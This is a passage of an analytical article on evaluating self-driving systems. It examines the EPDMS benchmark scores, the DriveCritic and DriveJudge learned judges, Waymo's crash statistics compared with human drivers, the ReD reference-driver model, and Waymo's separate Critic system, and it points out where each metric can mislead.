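| Planner | EPDMS, both stages | Progress | Drivable area | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 39.6 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 66.2 |
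| ZTRS | 48.1 | 66.6 | 97.5 | 44.0 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 69.6 | 99.1 | 28.4 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 70.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 36.0 |

ZTRS, SimScale and DrivoR all score higher than RAP while making less progress. Their caution may be sensible in such difficult scenes, but the scoring also encourages it. Some mistakes multiply the score by zero, which lowers it far more than slow driving does, so an uncertain planner can score better by driving slowly. PDM-Closed gets the maximum progress score because progress is measured relative to it. That alone could explain its 2.1-point lead over DrivoR. It also fails the EC check in almost two-thirds of scenes, and a passenger might well notice the changes of plan.

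### Human drivers do not get full marks

If EPDMS matched people's idea of good driving, the trained operators who recorded the NAVSIM scenes should score close to 1. Song and colleagues found that the operators average 0.92 on the training scenes and only 0.90 on the test scenes, where they average 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping. A policy can therefore beat the human recording just by driving further and staying nearer the lane centre, whether or not the scene called for it.

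The drivers often had good reason to lose those marks, since the *DriveCritic* annotator preferred their trajectories in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs. Song and colleagues found that EPDMS gave the higher score to the annotator's preferred trajectory in 41.4 per cent of the 1,166 pairs, less than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is partly because of how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. When two trajectories differ only in progress, EPDMS always ranks the faster one higher, so it was wrong in the 304 of these 503 pairs where the annotator preferred the slower human trajectory. Given the overall figure, this implies that EPDMS was right in about 43 per cent of the lane-keeping pairs. Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the rules and human judgement were likely to conflict, so these figures do not measure how reliable EPDMS is in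 ordinary traffic.

They also trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to pick the better trajectory. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0 per cent of pairs. But every pair contains the human trajectory, and the annotator preferred it in 912 pairs (608 + 304), so always choosing it would have scored 78.2 per cent. The model wasn't told which trajectory was the human's, so it had learned something, but it could have reached 76 per cent largely by recognising human driving. When the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories, the model picked the same trajectory in 81.8 per cent of pairs, so nearly a fifth of its choices depended on the order.

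Nobody measured whether a second annotator would agree with the first, which matters most for the progress-only pairs.

### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model differently. The model selects which of seven rules, such as lane keeping, progress and avoiding collisions, are relevant to the scene, and a program then computes the score from those rules alone. For the van, the model should switch off lane keeping. With the EPDMS weights, the passing car would then score 14/14 = 1 and the car that hangs back would score 12.75/14 = 0.91, so the passing car would rank higher, as it should.

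To train and test the system, they searched a large NVIDIA dataset for moments when the rules gave human drivers low scores. People labelled 10,732 of these segments according to whether the driving was reasonable in context. The segments yielded 33,577 two-second windows, of which the labellers judged only 15.3 per cent to be failures. Most of the low scores had therefore gone to driving that the labellers considered reasonable, such as crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck. The failures included running a red light and creeping too close to pedestrians.

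The main test used 1,083 windows, of which 23.3 per cent were failures. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance (in per cent) that the method scores a randomly chosen reasonable window above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked for a score | 48.59 |
| Gemini 3.1, asked for a score | 56.61 |
| EPDMS | 57.67 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked for a score | 68.67 |
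| DriveJudge, smaller model | 77.95 |
| DriveJudge, larger model | 78.90 |

EPDMS was barely better than chance. The test included only windows that a rule had scored low, and EPDMS would surely do better at separating ordinary driving from crashes. But these are the scenes where judgement matters most in an evaluation. The gap between 68.67 and 77.95 also suggests that a model does better when it chooses rules for a program to apply than when it estimates distances and gives a score itself.

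DriveJudge still makes many mistakes. At its best threshold, it classified 84 per cent of the windows correctly, but calling every window reasonable would have been right 76.7 per cent of the time. Some errors come from the rules, because even when the researchers used the human labels to choose which rules were relevant, the score matched only 93.8 per cent of those labels. The seven rules do not include traffic lights, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything could get full marks. Switching off a rule can also excuse poor driving. With lane keeping off, a car loses no marks for swinging needlessly wide around the van.

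Scoring with DriveJudge instead of EPDMS made little difference to how planners ranked. Sun, Xie and colleagues scored eight versions of existing planners on NAVSIM. DriveJudge gave all of them higher scores than EPDMS did, but only two swapped places, and those two were 0.001 apart on DriveJudge. Errors in individual scenes may average out when a researcher compares planners over thousands of scenes. They would matter more in training, where a policy can learn from every wrongly scored scene. Sun, Xie and colleagues tested DriveJudge only in open loop and have not yet used it as a reward.

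### The 304 missing pairs

On the preference pairs from *DriveCritic*, the larger DriveJudge model matched the preferred trajectory in 82.83 per cent of pairs, the *DriveCritic* model in 76.33 per cent, ADE in 70.53 per cent and EPDMS in 56.50 per cent. Simple distance from the recording (ADE) seems to be a much better measure of driving quality than a detailed set of rules (EPDMS).

ADE's score is an artefact, because every pair contains the human trajectory. That trajectory is at zero distance from itself, so ADE always ranks it first, and the score is just the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory.

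That share was 78.2 per cent before Sun, Xie and colleagues removed pairs that they considered ambiguous, which cut the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. ADE's 70.53 per cent means that the annotator preferred the human in 608 of the remaining pairs and the alternative in 254. The original set also had 254 pairs in which the annotator preferred the alternative. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human in all 304 of the removed pairs.

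There were also exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower human. The EPDMS result suggests that these were the pairs removed. EPDMS was right in about 483 of the original 1,166 pairs, and it should have been wrong in all 304 of these. Removing them would leave 483 correct out of 862, or 56.0 per cent, close to the reported 56.5. This also fits the paper's description, in which many of the removed pairs differed only in details such as creeping forward or standing still.

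The counts don't prove which pairs were removed, and removing a pair is arguably reasonable when neither trajectory is clearly better. But if this reading is right, the faster trajectory is now the correct answer in every remaining progress-only pair. The cleaned test could then no longer show whether a judge can tell a careful driver from a hesitant one, though it could still show whether the judge can identify why a driver left the lane centre.

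### Counting crashes on the road

Real driving avoids many of these problems, because whether a car crashed doesn't depend on how a score is weighted. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on its Safety Impact page. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
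|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, and cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both figures are counts of vehicles involved in crashes, rather than of crashes.

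The largest adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo assumes are 32 per cent of the total. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, instead of 82. The other two rows of the table don't use this adjustment.

An outside study found smaller but still large differences. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes that people normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge from each crash's description whether a person would have reported it, and they counted only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes as ones a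 person would have reported.

The results varied by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on the method. They cover different years and different kinds of crash, and only Waymo describes adjusting for where in the city its cars drive.

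Waymo's comparison leaves some questions open. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven too few miles, and gives no separate result for deaths. At the national average of one fatal crash per 91 million vehicle-miles, we would expect about three in 271 million miles, which is too few to compare. The comparison also pools many versions of the software, so a fault in the latest version could take a long time to appear in the results.

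The reductions also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96 per cent and those involving pedestrians by 93 per cent, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't show which vehicle was in front. If it was usually Waymo's, the following driver may have been careless, or the Waymo may have braked unexpectedly. A hesitant car could cause some of these crashes even if its record was excellent in every other category.

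### Comparing the car with a careful driver

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver. British law and the draft UN rules refer to a careful and competent driver, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash. Waymo therefore uses computer models of a driver to judge how its cars respond to danger.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimates when a sober driver who is watching the hazard would respond. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) applies it to reconstructed fatal crashes, and separates the ability to stay out of a dangerous situation from the ability to respond once in one. Waymo reports that, in a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

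In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It is based on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated driver that constantly predicts what will happen next. While events match its predictions, the simulated driver keeps to its plan. When another car does something unexpected, a measure of surprise builds up, and the driver makes a new plan once this passes a threshold. It responds sooner when the danger is more obvious, whereas the model driver in UN Regulation 157 always takes the same time to respond. It also has human limits, such as being unable to detect slow changes in distance far ahead and needing 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

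Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it behaved like real drivers when a car ahead braked and when an oncoming car crossed into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third situation, where another car failed to give way at a junction, and it again reproduced much of what people did. This tests the model better than adjusting it to fit all three situations would.

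Someone still has to specify what the modelled driver wants. The model's preferences are to keep up a chosen speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh control inputs, avoid or soften collisions, and keep a safety margin. This list looks a lot like a hand-written reward. The researchers also wrote in the relevant traffic norms separately for each situation. The experiments show that the model behaves like the people in the studies, but not that those people were careful and competent. A regulator who uses ReD as a standard would have to judge that separately.

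For the situations it covers, ReD is much more precise than the phrase in the law. If an oncoming car swerves towards the van, an engineer can compute what the model driver would have done and check whether the real car did at least as well. Waymo says ReD can also represent drivers who anticipate trouble and avoid it. But the published tests cover only emergencies, so they do not show whether ReD can determine how long a car should wait behind the van when nothing has gone wrong.

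### A second system that looks for bad driving

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the company covers more of ordinary driving. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic both to test the system and to train it with reinforcement learning.

Waymo has also built a separate AI system, the Critic, to find undesirable driving. It examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, checking whether the car drives safely, obeys traffic law, turns smoothly and brakes comfortably. Engineers then concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo writes that without an independent critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". A third system runs in the car and checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows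 it.

This arrangement avoids relying on one score. If the policy learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, a critic with different flaws may still flag the bad driving. But somebody had to decide what counts as undesirable, and the Critic has to judge scenes like those that divided the annotator in *DriveCritic*. Waymo does not report how often the Critic agrees with people, how many bad drives it misses, or whether the two systems learned from the same labels, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. The construction closure that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways came three months after this account, so the checks do not catch everything.

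### What an injury rate cannot settle

A low injury rate over 271 million miles is strong evidence of safety, far stronger than any simulated benchmark provides. Injuries are what people most want to avoid, the number of crashes is large enough to rule out luck, and a policy can't improve the rate by exploiting a badly chosen weight in a scoring formula.

The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is much weaker evidence that the cars obey the law, because most violations injure nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, and that one such pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would mean about 2,700 violations and three more injured children, but the reduction would still round to 82 per cent. Reports of violations, not the crash rate, revealed Waymo's real school-bus fault.

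Discourteous driving may also not show up in the crash figures. If a Waymo pulls out from behind the van and the oncoming driver brakes hard, there is no crash to count. If the oncoming driver instead swerves and hits a parked car without touching the Waymo, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out. Police records for human drivers don't list vehicles that made no contact, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair, but leaving them out means that neither side's figures include the harm.

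Hesitation is harder still to detect, because it can improve the injury rate. A car that waits behind the van for a minute after the road has cleared is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it delays the people queued behind it. EPDMS would not reliably detect this either, since each plan lasts four seconds and the progress check may not apply.

Legality, courtesy and hesitation are also better measured per encounter than per mile. A car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a stopped school bus, so a more useful measure of legality would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars waited for correctly. Courtesy could be measured by how often another driver had to brake hard when the car pulled out, and hesitation by how long the car waited after a safe gap appeared. Waymo's sensors probably record enough to estimate all three, although someone would first have to define a safe gap.
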